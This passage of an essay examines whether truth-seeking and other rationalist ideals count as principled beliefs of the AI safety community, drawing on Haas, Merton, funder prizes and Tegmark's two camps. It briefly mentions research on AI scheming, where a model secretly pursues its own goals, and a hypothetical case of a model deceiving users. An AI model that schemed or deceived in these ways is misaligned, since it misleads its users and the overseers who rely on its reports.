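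Each activity has some merit as a way of finding the truth. On a forum, anyone can criticise a paper within hours, though most critics will share its author's assumptions. Forecasters state their beliefs as numbers, so other people can later check how well calibrated they were. But nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to learn from it, and a guess can look like a measurement once someone puts it through a model.

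Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented some of this research, describes the community's moral convictions and knowledge claims as fused. A person who has devoted her life to preventing a catastrophe may find evidence for it more convincing than she should. By design, the study did not cover rival communities, so it cannot show that AI safety is more prone to this than, for example, research on bias in AI.

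Prizes are a clearer test because a funder can use them to pay for arguments against its own position. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its probabilities for various outcomes of AI and offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who changed them substantially. To reduce the risk of unfairly rejecting its critics, the fund also appointed superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) to look for deserving entries it had missed. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund closed.

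Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023, which received 135 entries. It also gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which produced some of the best evidence that Open Philanthropy worried too much about AI. The typical superforecaster in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the typical AI specialist put it at 3%.

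This supports openness to criticism as a working value, but the award cost the funder little. It comes to about 0.04% of the more than $205 million that Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, has given to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. A change in its grants would have been stronger evidence. Even so, a funder who accepted the lower estimate could reasonably have kept spending, since a 0.38% chance of extinction still means about 30 million expected deaths.

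### How alignment researchers check their results

In a pilot study from July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University looked for epistemic values in ten alignment papers. The study is part of his *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Four of the papers were about training models on human feedback, three about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), two about the internal workings of neural networks, and one about robustness.

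| What Navaie looked for | Papers, out of 10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst-case or adversarial tests** | 4 | 17–69% |
| **Transparency about materials and methods** | 1 | 2–40% |
| **Independent verification of the main claim** | 0 | 0–28% |
| **A real discussion of limitations or remaining risk** | 9 | 60–98% |
| **Complete reporting of results** | 1 | 2–40% |

The intervals are wide because the sample is so small. When none of n papers has a feature, the upper limit is

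1.96² ÷ (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 ÷ 13.84 = 0.28

so more than a quarter of all alignment papers could have independent verification without making this result very surprising. Navaie coded all the papers himself. He plans to have two people code at least thirty, which will show whether another reader would make the same judgments.

A larger sample would also not fix Navaie's measure of verification, which scored a paper zero unless it cited a replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its own main claim. Most researchers publish before anyone else can test their results, so a paper would usually score zero even if other teams later confirmed it. A better study would take papers two or three years old and search for later attempts to replicate them. It would also score ordinary machine learning papers in the same way, since Navaie describes independent replication as uncommon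 there.

The finding on limitations fits the rationalist ideal of admitting what one does not know, but several machine learning conferences also tell authors to discuss limitations or ask about them in a checklist. Navaie calls this a low bar. When he audited eight papers against a stricter standard, hardly any included a structured record of uncertainties or put numbers on the remaining risk. Rationalists routinely attach probabilities to their opinions, so if they had shaped how the field writes papers, one would expect more numbers.

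All four papers that reported worst-case tests were about red-teaming or robustness, where such tests are the subject of the research. This suggests that authors follow the customs of their specialism more than any ideal shared across the field. Navaie did not ask who the authors were or why they did the work, so the sample provides no evidence about rationalists in particular.

### The charge of insularity

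Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers have escaped the slowness of universities by cutting themselves off from outside criticism. Many of them share funders, offices, homes and partners. Some publish first on LessWrong, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where existing members decide whether a newcomer has earned their trust. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in frontier AI is like three years elsewhere.

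Hobbhahn's reason is a conflict between accuracy and impact. If AI may become dangerous within a few years, a researcher could do more good with a quick result that is probably right than with a slow one that reviewers have checked. An altruist might well choose the quick result, but someone who valued truth above everything would find that harder. The AI professor David Krueger heard more ordinary reasons when he asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoid the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write papers for those venues, or were too busy.

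Insularity reduces accuracy. Researchers who study language have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, reinvent existing methods because they have not read the older papers. Another group of critics compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with studies from about fifty years ago that exaggerated the language skills of apes. These critics accept that most safety researchers are genuinely worried about AI's effects on society, but they see that worry as a source of bias, since people who fear rogue AI may see it too readily in ambiguous behaviour. Their view is some evidence that altruism is the common motive, and a reason to doubt that altruism makes people more accurate.

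The researchers can fairly reply that peer reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and that some hand the job to ChatGPT. Researchers across machine learning now publish online before review, and forum discussions can be quicker and more detailed than journal review. Close personal ties are also common among academics. The community does not suppress this criticism, since Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the research Transformer criticised. Some researchers are now setting up an alignment journal that will pay reviewers and publish their names.

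These replies suggest that forums are better than bad peer review, but do not show that they are good enough. A paper's critics need to include people who would be pleased to see it fail. One Transformer reader, responding to the article, also objected that researchers who mostly talk to each other never learn to explain their work to anyone else, whereas climate scientists eventually did.

Transformer also reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter novel, with influencing their decision to enter the field. This is among the better evidence that rationalism brought people in, though it doesn't show whether they came for the ideals or for the warning about AI. Most academics used to consider the subject very fringe, so someone who joined in 2010 risked looking like a crank. Today MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, is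 nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and joining the field may lead to a prestigious career. Ambition is therefore a more plausible motive for recent recruits than for early ones.

### Whether other ideologies drive the field

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think the stated ideals hide the field's real inspiration. In a 2024 paper they trace the pursuit of human-level AI to seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope to use technology to transcend human limits or settle the universe. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies as a group descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, people who promise utopia through AI and people who warn of extinction belong to one tradition, which distracts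 from the harm AI already does. They want engineers to build systems that have narrow, well-defined uses and can be properly tested by others.

Some of the history supports their view. MIRI originally aimed to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky was clearly motivated by hope as well as fear. The largest numbers in the effective altruist case for AI safety also come from longtermism.

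The argument is weaker as an account of what moves individuals. A person can join a movement without sharing its founders' beliefs, or even knowing about them. In 2023, James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected that an earlier version of the argument treated a varied set of people as a conspiracy and ignored the left-wing history of some of their ideas. The members of the supposed bundle also want different things. Moskovitz stopped funding rationalist projects, and MIRI is campaigning to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which some transhumanists hope for most. Gebru and Torres could answer that related groups often disagree, but the more disagreement the label covers, the less it helps to predict what anyone will do.

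The fear of losing control of machines is also older than several of the seven ideologies. In 1960, four decades before Yudkowsky founded his institute, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines grew more capable. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which is critical of the field, quotes his warning.

Gebru and Torres's claim would be easier to judge if someone asked safety researchers what future they hope for and whether they would continue their work without that hope. If most would quit on learning that AI could never bring immortality or settle other planets, hope for utopia would explain much of the motivation they attribute to concern for humanity. If they would continue because they still thought AI might kill people now alive, the seven ideologies would be part of the field's history but would not explain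 their motives well.

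## Whether epistemic ideals count as principled beliefs

An epistemic community's principled beliefs are values that its members share and can give as their reason for acting together. Individual members may have other motives. A chemist might have studied the ozone layer because she enjoyed chemistry and still have agreed with her colleagues that governments ought to protect people from ultraviolet light. So even if a love of truth brought many rationalists into AI safety, it might not be a principled belief of the field, because the number of people an ideal recruited doesn't settle whether it is one.

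### What the definition requires

Haas writes that principled beliefs provide a "value-based rationale" for what a community's members do together. He does not define "principled" separately, though he once glosses it as "normative". Political scientists often use the definition in Goldstein and Keohane's *Ideas and foreign policy* (1993), a collection on how beliefs affect governments. It defines principled beliefs as criteria for telling right from wrong and just from unjust. The belief that torture is wrong is principled, while the belief that trade sanctions reduce torture is causal.

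Haas thought that an epistemic community's ethical standards come from its members' approach to the issue they work on rather than from a professional code. He also attributed the members' solidarity partly to "cosmopolitan beliefs of promoting collective betterment".

From all this one can draw four questions to ask about any ideal:

1. Is it normative, meaning a view about what people ought to do, or only a taste or a useful method?
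2. Do the members of the community share it?
3. Does it give them a reason to act together?
4. Is it more than a standard for judging claims to knowledge? If not, it belongs with the notions of validity.

| Ideal | Normative? | Shared? | Reason to act together? | More than a standard of validity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth-seeking** | Yes, for those who hold it as a duty | Widely, among rationalists and scientists | For protecting honest inquiry, yes; for choosing an AI policy, doubtful | Partly |
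| **Taking arguments seriously** | Yes, for those who think it dishonest to accept a conclusion and ignore it | Many praise it, but some want strict limits | Only once people agree on an argument and on what matters | Yes, since it concerns conduct |
| **Intellectual challenge** | No | Many feel it, but about different problems | No | It is not a standard of validity, but it is not a value of the right kind either |
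| **Impartial altruism** | Yes | Among effective altruists; less clearly across AI safety | Yes | Yes |

Intellectual challenge is the easiest motive to rule out as a principled belief. A logician who loves the five-and-ten problem does not think a friend who prefers botany is doing anything wrong, and if the logician finds a better puzzle, she has no reason to stay with her colleagues.

Impartial altruism is a good candidate for a principled belief, though there is some doubt about whether enough people share it. Some researchers may be working for their own families or for the pleasure of the work, and nobody knows how many.

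Taking arguments seriously is a norm that covers both how people judge claims and what they do afterwards. But it cannot unite people who have accepted different arguments. Truth-seeking is the hardest case, and most of the disagreement is about whether it counts as a principled belief.

### Merton's argument that scientific norms are moral

Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described four norms that scientists regard as binding. Universalism requires them to judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the nationality, race or character of the person making it. "Communism", in Merton's sense, is the common ownership of discoveries, which obliges scientists to publish what they find. Disinterestedness means not letting personal gain distort one's work, and organised scepticism means examining every claim critically before accepting it.

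Merton, an American sociologist, agreed that these norms are useful, since they help scientists extend reliable knowledge. But he thought scientists also follow them because they believe them "right and good", and he called the norms "moral as well as technical" prescriptions. Part of his evidence was the indignation scientists feel when somebody breaks them.

One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who kept important discoveries to himself. Leaving his experiments unpublished did not make them less reliable, so he violated no standard of validity. Yet Aldous Huxley wrote that people's admiration for such a man is mixed with a feeling that he is "selfish and anti-social", which is a complaint about how he treated other people.

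Merton also had an account of how a useful practice becomes a moral one. Three centuries earlier, natural philosophers had to justify science as a means to other ends, such as economic benefit and the glorification of God. As discoveries accumulated, scientists came to see the pursuit of knowledge as an end in itself. Something similar could have happened to Yudkowsky's readers. He recommended truth-seeking to people who had something to protect, but a young reader could adopt the ideal and keep it without ever having anything to protect.

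People can accept such norms without living up to them. Hillmert (2021), in *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science*, argues that social scientists have never fully put Merton's principles into practice but have increasingly accepted them as norms. Their acceptance would satisfy Haas's definition, which concerns what members believe, but would not be enough to predict what they do.

Yudkowsky distrusted duty as a motive for seeking truth, but truth-seeking comes closest to a principled belief when people see it as a duty. Someone who thinks that everyone owes society the truth has grounds to object when a company hides a failed safety test, and can join with others to do something about it. Curiosity alone doesn't give a person grounds to object to other people's lack of it.

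### Policies that truth-seekers could support together

Such people might ask governments for at least three things. One is honest reporting of risk, which would require companies to publish their estimates of how likely their systems are to cause serious harm, with their reasons. Another is open evaluation, in which outsiders test the systems and publish the results whether or not the company likes them. A third is legal protection for whistleblowers, so that an employee who reveals that her company misled the public does not lose her job.

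An altruist would probably want all of these too, because hidden dangers can kill people. A case in which the truth is reassuring can help show whether truth-seeking adds anything to altruism. An employee of a safety institute might find that her colleagues have exaggerated how often a model deceives its users, and that their false figure is helping to pass a law that would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Someone who cared only about the catastrophe might hope she would keep quiet, but someone who held truth-seeking as a duty would want her to have the same legal protection as an employee of an AI company.

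If most rationalists would defend her, they share a belief about right and wrong, distinct from altruism, that gives them a reason to act collectively. Nobody has surveyed them on this. Their support for prizes that reward critics of the case for AI risk suggests that many would defend her, although supporting a prize is a much smaller sacrifice than losing a law.

MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep most of its new research private suggests that its epistemic ideals were not principled beliefs. The decision breached Merton's norm of open communication, which he regarded as the opposite of secrecy. MIRI's researchers could still seek the truth among themselves, so they did not abandon the ideal altogether, but they put safety first when sharing what they knew seemed to endanger people.

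### The case for calling them notions of validity

While preparing Haas's special issue, its contributors discussed something very close to the rationalist ideal. In a footnote, Haas lists several characteristics that came up, including shared patterns of reasoning and a shared commitment to producing and applying knowledge. He says people associate these with epistemic communities, but he left them out of the formal definition.

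Haas also rejected an older definition from the sociologists Burkart Holzner and John Marx, who had used "epistemic community" for people who share a faith in the scientific method as a way of reaching the truth. He objected that such people may still interpret ambiguous data differently. He wanted members to believe in the truth and usefulness of something more specific, as the ozone scientists believed that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone.

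Most of Yudkowsky's twelve virtues count as notions of validity. Evenness, empiricism and precision are all criteria for weighing claims, and rationalists set these criteria themselves, as Haas's definition requires. Haas's remark about ethics also counts against treating the virtues as principled beliefs. Rationalists hold themselves to the same standards whether they are discussing AI, diets or house prices, so the standards cannot have come from their approach to any one issue and are more like a professional code, although rationalists do not share a profession.

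In the special issue's case study on whaling, M. J. Peterson distinguishes cetologists (scientists who study whales) from the managers of the whaling industry and the environmentalists who lobbied against it. All three groups could have agreed that somebody should count the whales honestly. But they could not have decided from an honest count alone whether to catch as many whales as the population could replace each year or to stop hunting altogether.

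Merton answers part of this question by pointing out that rules of method are often both practical devices and moral obligations. Haas's definition doesn't prevent one ideal from appearing under two headings. For example, the rule that a researcher must report unwelcome results can be both a test of good evidence and something she owes her readers.

Merton has less of an answer to the objection that epistemic ideals leave people without an aim. He writes that scientists have worked under the patronage of the Medici, Louis XIV and Peter the Great. In 1914, ninety-three German scientists and scholars, including Max Planck, signed a nationalist manifesto, and scientists on both sides of the war began to disparage the enemy's research. Merton considered this a lapse from universalism, and noted that people could condemn it as bias only because they accepted the norm. But even a scientist who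 judged every foreign paper fairly would have needed another reason to support or oppose the war.

### Two camps with the same habits of argument

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) describes a disagreement that looks like a good test of whether shared epistemic norms lead to a shared policy. He divides the community into two camps. People in Camp A think that superintelligence is inevitable, because of competition, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B want nobody to race towards it, because they expect the result to be loss of control, tyranny or extinction.

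The camps were hard to tell apart in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined campaigners in signing the statement on extinction risk. In October 2025 a new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until developing it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. He finds that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for new medicines.

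Tegmark posted his essay on LessWrong, where people from both camps replied under the same norms of discussion. An OpenAI employee refused to sign the 2025 statement but urged any colleague who agreed with it to sign. The employee thought nobody had defined superintelligence well enough to ban it. They also thought that transparency was the key to making AI go well, and that a ban would drive companies or countries to develop superintelligence in secret. Another reader liked the condition about scientific agreement but did not trust the public to decide, citing Brexit as a warning. A third had once wanted to build superintelligence before someone evil did, but changed sides after realising how hard alignment is.

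Other people rejected the division. One wanted governments to attempt global coordination while researchers prepared for its failure, and thought that a fairly responsible company should not stop on its own. Another writer's reply to Tegmark, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, called his framing counterproductive. A reader who accepted the two camps still considered it bad form to encourage factions on LessWrong, because people reason worse once they see themselves as on a side. Tegmark's critics appealed to truth-seeking as a rule about how members should treat one another, which gives it some moral force within the community.

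One of his defenders answered that the norms that make LessWrong pleasant and help people find the truth are not always the ones most likely to keep their families alive. Sometimes, the defender wrote, people have to fight hard and even shame others. This member of the community saw truth-seeking and survival as separate values and was prepared to put survival first.

It is tempting to conclude from the two camps that truth-seeking is not a principled belief. But people who agree on every value could split in the same way. Consider two impartial altruists who both put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and at 40% if a careless rival does. They are deciding whether the careful company should race, or stop and campaign for a ban. If s is the chance that the campaign succeeds, and a successful ban removes the danger completely, then stopping leaves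 a risk of

(1 − s) × 40%

An altruist who puts s at 30% gets 28%, which is worse than 20%, and joins Camp A. One who puts it at 70% gets 12% and joins Camp B. The numbers are invented, and real members of the camps disagree about much more than s. But if a principled belief had to settle a policy by itself, impartial altruism, truth-seeking and the value behind the ozone protocol would all fail to qualify. Haas expected values and causal beliefs to produce advice together.

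### Progress studies as a better test

A more informative comparison would be with people who share the epistemic norms, and perhaps the causal beliefs, but want different things. Progress studies comes close. The economist Tyler Cowen and the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison proposed it in 2019 as the study of how scientific and economic progress happens and how to increase it, and a movement has since formed around the idea. Brennan considers the movement another truth-seeking community, inspired by the rationalists, that wants to do good but has a different idea of what is good.

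A second invented case shows how much this can matter. Two people agree that launching a superintelligence today would have a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that waiting ten years would reduce this to 3%. With eight billion people alive, the delay is worth about

0.02 × 8,000,000,000 = 160,000,000 lives

About 60 million people die every year, so some 600 million would die during the ten-year delay. If a safe superintelligence could have saved more than roughly a quarter of them, someone who counts only people now alive should want to launch it immediately, but someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent should want to wait. Neither has misread the evidence, so better calibration would not resolve their disagreement.

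Not everyone in progress studies reasons like this, and Brennan says that its members and effective altruists get along well. But the case shows that truth-seeking cannot supply the main aim of AI safety policy. The two people would still share one political interest, since both need the 5% and the 3% to be honest figures. Truth-seeking is enough to give people with different values a reason to act together on the narrower goal of making AI companies disclose what they know.

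### Adding the wish to survive

Someone who wants to count epistemic ideals among the principled beliefs of AI safety can reply that Haas wrote of a *set* of beliefs. Perhaps truth-seeking only has to work alongside some minimal value, such as the survival of humanity. The members' shared reasoning might then run:

1. Human extinction would be terrible.
2. People ought to face what the evidence supports, however unwelcome or strange it is, and act on it.
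3. The evidence supports a serious risk that advanced AI will cause extinction.
4. People ought therefore to act together to reduce that risk.

The first step, the wish to survive, gives these people their aim, and without it nothing follows about what to do. Anyone who believes the third step, for whatever reason, can reach the same conclusion without the second. So on a strict reading, the wish to survive is the only principled belief they need.

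The second step may still explain why this community exists. Nearly everyone would agree that extinction would be terrible, but very few people organised to prevent AI from causing it when the idea sounded like science fiction. If those few did so because they felt obliged to follow an odd argument to its conclusion, their epistemic ideals were part of the reason they acted together. Haas's phrase "value-based rationale" can cover that on the most favourable reading of the definition.

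A community that combined truth-seeking with a wish for humanity to survive could have principled beliefs distinct from those of effective altruism. This would not show that the field can do without altruism, however, because a wish for humanity to survive is normally a form of concern for other people. That concern need not be impartial. A father who wants his daughter to grow up can support a ban on superintelligence for her sake, and since signing a petition takes him almost no effort, he does not face the arithmetic that made partial concern such a poor reason for a whole career.

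Valuing survival also gives little guidance on policy. The two people who disagreed about the ten-year delay both wanted humanity to survive, and so do the heads of the AI companies, judging by the statement they signed in 2023. To agree on a policy, members have to agree on how much risk is worth taking for how much benefit.

### How scholars have applied the idea to AI experts

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, asked why AI researchers, engineers and campaigners had been so politically active since 2013 and whether their activism would last. He included principled beliefs in his definition of an epistemic community, but when he argued that people in AI form one, he cited their strongly shared causal beliefs, shared notions of validity and common policy projects, and did not mention principled beliefs.

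His examples suggest that they had some. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, and Google then said it would not renew the contract. In the same year fifty signatories pledged to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was helping an arms company build autonomous weapons. KAIST soon promised not to work on such weapons. A researcher could be perfectly calibrated and see no objection to either project. The protesters presumably thought it wrong to help machines kill people, or wrong to do so without proper human control.

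Later work on AI safety pays more attention to the moral element. *Whose Safety?* lists a commitment to preventing catastrophic harm separately from the researchers' shared methods, roughly as Haas would have. Ahmed and colleagues found that the field's moral convictions were fused with its claims to knowledge. If they are right, the members' beliefs may be impossible to sort neatly into Haas's categories, because the members themselves do not separate the two.

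In *Distinguishing Principled Beliefs from Causal Beliefs in American Foreign Policy*, Blanken and Overbaugh (2023) argue that US leaders confused principled beliefs about what was right with causal beliefs about how the world works when they tried to establish a global liberal order between 1990 and 2016. Blanken and Overbaugh consider the consequences of this confusion pernicious.

One person who replied to Tegmark may have made a similar mistake by refusing to treat Camp A's position as just another view and comparing its members to the statisticians who denied that smoking causes cancer. Whether a race to superintelligence would kill everyone is a causal question, and people who treat one answer to it as a sign of bad character will find it harder to change their minds if the evidence turns against them. But some of those statisticians did deserve blame for letting tobacco money affect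 their judgment, and someone who considers truth-seeking a duty has good grounds for blaming anyone in an AI company who lets money affect theirs.

### Later criticism of Haas's criteria

If Haas's criteria are doubtful, it matters less whether rationalist ideals satisfy them. According to Machoň, the most serious criticism was Dunlop's (2000) objection that Haas gives great weight to shared beliefs and methods but doesn't allow for them to change. MIRI's history shows why this matters. It began by trying to speed up smarter-than-human AI and now campaigns against it, and its leaders' causal beliefs and policy changed almost completely in a quarter of a century.

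Truth-seeking was among the few commitments Yudkowsky kept throughout, and he could reasonably say that it made him change his policy. This supports treating it as basic to the community. However, his hope for a much better future for humanity was also constant.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that scholars have hardly developed the concept of epistemic communities since 1992, and that they have mostly applied it to groups of scientists, one case at a time. Machoň explains that Cross instead looks at how closely a group holds together. Cross expects a community to have more influence if its members share a culture, select and train newcomers carefully, and meet often, especially in private. The culture includes common goals, symbols, a heritage to pass on and a sense of being one team.

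Rationalists would score well on most of this. They have the Sequences as a heritage, CFAR workshops as training, and shared houses in the Bay Area for informal meetings. Truth-seeking could then matter a great deal as part of members' identity, even if it did not meet Haas's criterion. However, a close-knit group can push for almost anything. Knowing that rationalists are close-knit would help predict how hard they will push, but one would still need to know what they value to predict what they will push for.

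### What governments could expect

Haas thought that experts' power over policy comes mainly from their claim to knowledge, backed by tests of validity. On this view, rationalist ideals could be politically valuable even if they are only notions of validity rather than principled beliefs, provided that officials trust the tests. Haas was not sure that outsiders could always recognise or evaluate a community's tests. For example, a civil servant may not trust an argument more because it survived criticism on LessWrong, though she can look up how often a forecaster's past predictions came true.

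If epistemic ideals are only notions of validity, and members share no other values, then the AI safety community is closer to a profession than to an epistemic community. Its members would agree about how to argue, but each would be exposed to the pressures of their own job. There is already a little evidence of this. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading AI company told him they would have signed the 2025 statement if they hadn't feared for their career. Haas expected a community's shared beliefs to outweigh this kind of pressure.

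If truth-seeking is a principled belief, officials should expect candid advice that is sometimes inconvenient to the advisers themselves. Members would press for disclosure and outside testing under any government, and would say so publicly if AI turned out to be safer than they had feared. That should make them more credible, but it could also make them less persuasive. Belfield lists five conditions, taken from Cross, in which epistemic communities tend to succeed. One is that they form a more cohesive and certain coalition than their competitors. Honest forecasters who disagree cannot offer certainty, and at the February 2026 summit their estimates of the chance of disaster ran from 5% to 95%.

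Haas noted that politicians may also cite honest probabilities to justify waiting and watching, leaving the decision to whoever holds office next. For example, a minister told that the risk is somewhere between 5% and 95% can easily commission another study instead of acting.

If the members share both truth-seeking and a wish for humanity to survive, they may have influence without agreeing on a single policy. Adler (1992) suggests that the American arms-control experts whose ideas led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 were several factions with common ground against various rivals. They still gave the government its basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union. Tegmark's two camps could play a similar part where they agree. Both have reason to want companies to report dangers honestly and let outsiders test their systems, so either camp would probably give an official much the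 same advice about such rules. But if she asked whether to ban superintelligence, she would get opposite answers from people with equal expertise.
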